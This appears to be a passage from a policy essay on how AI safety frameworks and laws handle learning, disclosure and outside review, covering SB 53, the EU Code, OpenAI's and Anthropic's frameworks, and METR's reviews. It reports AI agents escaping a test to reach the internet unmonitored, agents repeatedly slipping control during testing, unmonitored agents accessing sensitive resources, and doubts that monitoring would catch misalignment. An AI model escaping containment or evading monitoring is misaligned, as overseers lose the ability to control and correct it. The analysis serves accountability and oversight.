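The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the law's reporting duties. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The legislature had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relayed Politico's report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On 18 September,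 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### The EU's Code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give their full framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of adopting or updating it. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

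The Code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a learning routine. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework's text but not of the company's conduct. Under the Code, a company must assess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. The assessment must cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it. The company must also record any failures and the reasons for them, and plan corrections. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

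Outsiders see little of this, so the Code relies on the regulator, roughly as American nuclear utilities relied on INPO and the NRC. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, access to models or recalls until a year later. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company has much more to lose in Europe than under SB 53. The Code may go out of date. A statement issued with the safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a request that the Commission set up a way of updating the Code.

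New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. The amended law "closely tracks" California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws have a $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, which may be the most important difference from California's law. The department might therefore be able to demand more exact frameworks without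 a new law.

### One document for the law, another for practice

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

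| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | No legal computing threshold | Models covered by the two laws, once released and in some cases during internal use |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
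| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| If the risk is too high | No release; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release without further safeguards |
| Changes | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Legal department oversees, and two boards or their committees review material changes |
| Timetable | Review at least once a year | Assessment at least once a year; changes and reasons published within 30 days |

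The two documents overlap heavily on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Tiers 2 and 3 have almost the same definitions as High and Critical. Elsewhere, the legal document is broader. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but a year later it had to address harmful manipulation because the EU Code lists it. OpenAI calls its approach to this danger exploratory, sets no tiers for it, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

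The legal document is weaker on stopping development because it omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt at the Critical level. OpenAI had to interpret that promise when it found that it could not rule out that level for Astra. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and the document OpenAI has designated as its framework does not contain the promise. But a court might not accept that designation, because the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which could also describe the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and the legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. Even if a court accepted the designation, a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk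 in either document could still break the law.

Anthropic made a similar division before OpenAI did. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. It is less clear whether Google keeps a separate compliance document.

### Do two documents protect learning or hide it?

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a reason to be suspicious of such divisions. They argued that organisations adopt many plans, offices and procedures because the people they depend on regard these as proper, not because they help with the work. When the formal structure suits the work badly, the organisation often keeps the structure while staff do what the work seems to need. Managers avoid close inspection, and outsiders continue to trust the formal structure. Meyer and Rowan called this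 decoupling. They did not regard it as simple fraud, since it can leave people free to solve practical problems that the official procedure ignores.

On this account, a legal document could protect learning by meeting the demand for a stable text, so that the safety staff are free to revise their own documents. It could also hide a lack of learning, because lawyers can keep the official text up to date whatever happens in the laboratory.

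If the division protects learning, a company should revise its voluntary document more freely afterwards. Anthropic revised the RSP three times in the 27 months before the division and five times in the seven months after it. But Karnofsky had begun arguing for the largest of those revisions in February 2025, before SB 53 became law. OpenAI does not appear to have revised the Preparedness Framework in the six months after its own division, although its practice changed a great deal. Two companies with opposite results are too few to show what effect the division has.

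There is some evidence of decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, meaning a gap between a document and daily work. In May, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that its security "environments are continuously monitored" and that its models run in isolation, with outgoing connections restricted by default. In July, hundreds of its agents reached the internet from a test, and its chief scientist later admitted that nobody had been monitoring the escaped model. OpenAI could reply that those passages are about protecting model weights from theft, and that a barrier can exist and still fail. But a reader of the May document would have expected much closer supervision than there was.

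The two documents may also become inconsistent. OpenAI has promised a new Preparedness Framework, and the legal document takes its cyber and biological tiers from the current one. If OpenAI changes the definitions in one document, readers will be able to see whether it changes the other and explains why within 30 days.

### Investigators use older laws

So far, the main legal actions over the companies' safety practices have relied on consumer protection and nuisance law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs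 testify in expanding AI safety probe* that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later. These demands gather evidence and are not findings of wrongdoing. The request for marketing materials suggests, but does not prove, that the FTC is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and obstructed the investigation by withholding details of incidents. The caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

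No court has tested these allegations yet. One is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. The count doesn't show how serious they were, and some may have been trivial.

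California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with court orders, repayments and any profits from the alleged violations. A single maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, or 400 times as much, so how the two compare in total depends largely on how the court counts violations. A court order telling OpenAI how to run its tests could matter more than the money.

Private groups can't sue under SB 53's penalty clause, but some are suing under the older Unfair Competition Law. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies.

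### Does liability make companies promise less?

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking promises, but not for declining to make them. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to describe its processes broadly, avoid numbers and write "may" instead of "will". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses this kind of wording for outside assessors, one of the ten subjects that California requires a framework to address: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The lack of a promise to halt is also consistent with such advice.

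However, the law also made OpenAI take on new commitments. The company now addresses a danger it had dropped, uses a much lower figure for severe harm, and must publish its reasons for material changes by a deadline. Under the EU Code, it has also committed to correct any failure to follow its framework. Liability seems to have added subjects and procedures to the framework without making OpenAI promise stricter action on any of them.

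OpenAI has not explained why its two texts differ or why it left out the promise to halt. It may have considered the promise irrelevant to a law that doesn't require one. Companies also weakened promises before they faced these penalties. OpenAI removed its promise of independent audits in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, after the law had taken effect, but Karnofsky's reasons for the change predated the law and did not depend on it. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in April 2026. A fair test of the law's effect would compare similar companies that it does and does not cover, but it covers all the leading American developers.

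Promising less in a framework would also offer limited protection. California's suit relies on statements and internal policies that no law on frameworks required, so a company can face a claim over a blog post or an unpublished rule. That risk might lead companies to say less overall, which would be worse for outsiders than a cautious framework. It might also encourage them to make sure their statements are true.

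The amount of detail the law demands partly determines how strongly liability discourages firm promises. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California faces in applying SB 53. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and government bodies checking the companies' claims. They warn that acting too early could entrench bad rules and that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

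Checking compliance is the weaker part of this arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection. Companies must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but the law gives the office no power to inspect a company or demand the underlying tests.

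More detail would help an investigator only if every company had to provide it. While detail is optional, a company that states the exact test, safeguard and decision-maker for each threshold risks penalties that a vaguer rival avoids. A rule requiring all large developers to state these three things would remove that disadvantage. Developers could still choose their own thresholds and revise them if they gave reasons.

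## Published risk reports, dated goals and outside review

Anthropic's current RSP sets out when the company must report on its risks and what the reports must discuss, but leaves open which safeguards future models will need. Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals and lets some outsiders read evidence that it withholds from the public.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal model that could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including any that does large-scale research entirely on its own. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If an internal model is significantly more dangerous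 than its predecessors, Anthropic has 30 days to publish such an analysis. One critic argued that Anthropic failed to meet an earlier version of this requirement when it launched Claude Mythos in April, and Anthropic revised the rule in May.

For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards, and assess the risk that remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. It can't simply point out that its rivals are just as dangerous, because it has promised to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms.

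The requirements to review past decisions and changes are the closest to a learning routine. Anthropic must report notable changes in its safeguards since the last report and list any Roadmap goals that it changed or failed to meet. It must also reconsider its decisions to start using new internal models, in light of what it has learned since. Anthropic can still weaken a safeguard after describing it in a Risk Report, but it must report any significant departure from that description.

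Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which ran to 186 pages, on 14 August 2026. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The lapse began when Anthropic introduced ASL-3 and was continuing when it published its first Risk Report in February. The August report also described a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had disclosed much that it did not have to.

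### When outsiders must see the full text

Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report for reasons that include complying with the law, keeping trade secrets, protecting public safety and preserving someone's privacy. It has to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly.

An external review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

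Anthropic set up the trust to oversee the company's public mission. Version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, allowed the trust to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, even when neither condition applies. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly on training, tests and safeguards. But a review the trust requests may be private. The trust can't veto an ordinary release or a change to the RSP, since the board only has to consult it about changes to the policy.

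The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they comment on whether the public redactions are justified. They may publish anything except confidential information. But they can receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to respond. Anthropic may therefore have acted on the report's conclusions before anyone outside has commented on them.

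Before November 2026, Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models had crossed the AI research threshold, so the two conditions did not require it to seek a review. It is unclear whether they do now. Anthropic based its November finding on its overall pace and on models it expected to build, but whether a review is required depends on whether a model in the report is highly capable. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic could argue that no model in it is highly capable. The trust could request a review even if the conditions do not require one.

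### How Anthropic sets and changes its goals

On its Roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) lists its current safety goals with target dates and a log of changes. All full-time employees, the board and the trust can see an unredacted version. Anthropic may change a goal at any time, but it has promised to try not to weaken one just because it is out of reach. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic itself says falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

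When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). This helps readers understand even trivial changes. In July, Anthropic changed one deadline on the page from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typing error. The log entry from May confirms that Anthropic had set 30 September, so the change did not extend the deadline.

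One of the February goals concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could defeat its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It also decided in advance to judge the result by writing a report on whether its own findings were more substantial overall than the participants'.

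In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on the 6th, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

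This result is impressive, but it doesn't fully match the original wording of the goal. The comparison used only the biological filters, though the goal also covered chemical weapons. The goal also referred to the participants' collective ability, but the published figures compare the system with the best single submission each time. Many people working separately might find a wider variety of attacks than the best of them finds alone. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, which may address both points.

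| Goal | Set in 2026 | First target date | Position on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | February | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | February | 1 April 2026 | Report finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Policy proposals for governments | February | 1 July 2026 | Reported complete on 8 July |
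| Checks that models follow Claude's Constitution | February | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July; retired on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming | February | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Two security prototypes | April | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | First date moved to 30 September; both "broadly achieved" |
| Automated investigation of attacks | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
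| Records of all critical AI development | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | February | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened in October |
| Proposal on outside evaluators | October | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | October | 15 January 2027 | Open |

Of these eleven goals, Anthropic has reported five complete, retired one and left five open. It altered three of them: the Constitution checks, the prototypes and the company-wide security improvements. It hasn't described any goal as missed.

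A stricter grader would probably count the Constitution goal as a partial miss. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic had planned to check samples of its training data against it and to thoroughly test its arguments that its models are well aligned. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date and admitted that it had tested those arguments less extensively than planned. It had also stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later check found nothing new either. Anthropic's reason for stopping the checks was based on experience, but it published that reason only after the deadline.

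The archive also lets readers compare Anthropic's forecasts with the results. Anthropic was only moderately confident about the part of the Constitution goal that involved interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but later reported good progress on it. It fell short on the thorough testing of its arguments, which belonged to the part about which it had "high confidence".

The first prototype was a small trial of what Anthropic's work would be like under extreme security. Ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to put more effort into security across the company. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built trial environments and planned to run some of its models in isolation soon, so the postponement doesn't seem to have been a way to abandon the work. But it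 had given little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan, yet it graded the project as broadly achieved.

Anthropic does all of this grading itself. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover results. Anthropic has to list missed goals in its Risk Reports, so reviewers of a report could comment on them. They could also do their own grading if Anthropic gave them the unredacted Roadmap.

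### METR's review of October 2026

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, beginning with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its criticism seems to have changed some of the later reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section, from the February report, did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated assessment on its page about that review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. It had done the same two months earlier with a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

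In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another section, from the August report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

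METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An invented example shows why that second doubt is serious. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model would pass Anthropic's checks 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the 20% to

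(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, the same calculation gives about 17%, so that person learns very little from the pass.

Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of the report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People with only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if they read carefully and Anthropic wrote nothing false.

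### What a published text reveals about practice

Redactions were more extensive in METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible and may even be a good one for safety, but readers still can't check the conclusions. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

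Even an unredacted report is written by the company about itself. In October, the reviewers could check whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but not whether its staff worked as the company described. Someone reading only the text could not have found the gap in the filters for contractors unless Anthropic had mentioned it. Such admissions are good evidence of practice, and much stronger than reassuring descriptions, because a company has little reason to invent them.

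Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

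In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The RSP excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or who are related to, live with or are romantically involved with anyone there, but it doesn't exclude friends.

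In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR expressed doubts about whether Anthropic's models were still below the AI research threshold in July. Those doubts don't look like the work of a captured reviewer. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish its disagreement but can't make Anthropic act on it.

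Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate important questions directly and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. The redactions in November show how hard it will be to publish the best evidence when it is also commercially valuable.

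### A minimum that only outsiders may loosen

In the delegation model, the best arrangement was a minimum standard that left the company free to choose anything above it, but only if the company couldn't lower the minimum itself. One way to ensure this would be to let the company strengthen the standard at any time but require an outside body's consent to weaken it. This would protect the public when a rule becomes burdensome to follow.

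No frontier AI company seems to have such a rule. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, but its own board can amend that promise. The FAA's promise not to use pilots' reports against them comes closer, because the agency wrote it into federal regulations.

A company could weaken this arrangement by setting the minimum at what it already does or by choosing a friendly outside body. Later, it could claim that a new model falls outside the rule, as xAI did with its coding model. The outside body could also do harm by delaying the replacement of an outdated safeguard with a better one. It would have less reason to object if the minimum specified a result, such as how long a filter must withstand skilled attackers, rather than a particular tool.

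### Notice before loosening

Under a notice rule, a company could tighten a standard immediately but would have to give, say, 60 days' notice before loosening one. Employees, governments and customers who had relied on the old wording would then have time to object or change their plans.

Such a rule would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. With 60 days' notice, the looser standard would not have taken effect until 13 July. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or openly break its policy, and outsiders would have seen which it chose.

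None of the three largest frameworks requires a company to give advance notice before loosening it. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect, and California's law allows even later publication. A company could get around a notice rule by calling a looser standard a clarification, or by changing its practice without changing the text. It could also announce several possible loosenings early and later use whichever one it needed. To prevent such stockpiling, a notice could lapse if the company doesn't adopt the change within a few months.

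### Reasons with every change

Publishing the reason for a change helps outsiders tell whether a company has learned something or is retreating from a commitment. This is the most widely used of the four designs. Anthropic and OpenAI both give reasons in their change logs, and the laws in California and the EU require explanations. The RSP only requires Anthropic to record the differences between versions, so Anthropic could stop giving reasons without breaking its policy.

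Companies can also easily fake their reasons for revising a framework. "We have learned more about the threat" fits almost any revision, and a company can leave an awkward change out of its list of changes, as OpenAI did with two in 2025. A company would find it harder to invent a reason if it had to state what it had expected, what happened instead and where the evidence is. Anthropic came close to this when it explained why it ended its routine data checks. It described what it tried and what it found, but did not publish the underlying results.

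### Confidential annexes

A confidential annex lets a few outsiders read and assess evidence that a company can't safely publish. It protects trade secrets and details that could help attackers without requiring the public to take the company's word for everything. The EU's Code uses a similar arrangement for the frameworks themselves.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part voluntarily in an outside review, a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could not see the redacted material, but they knew that METR had reviewed it and where it was important to the conclusions.

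A company could abuse a confidential annex by putting embarrassing material in it and calling the material sensitive. It could also choose an undemanding outside reviewer or keep control over what the reviewer may publish. Reviewers can counter the misuse of the sensitive label by stating whether the withheld evidence makes the company look better or worse than the public text does. METR did this in October when it reported that the withheld examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Under the terms of that review, however, Anthropic could have blocked that statement.
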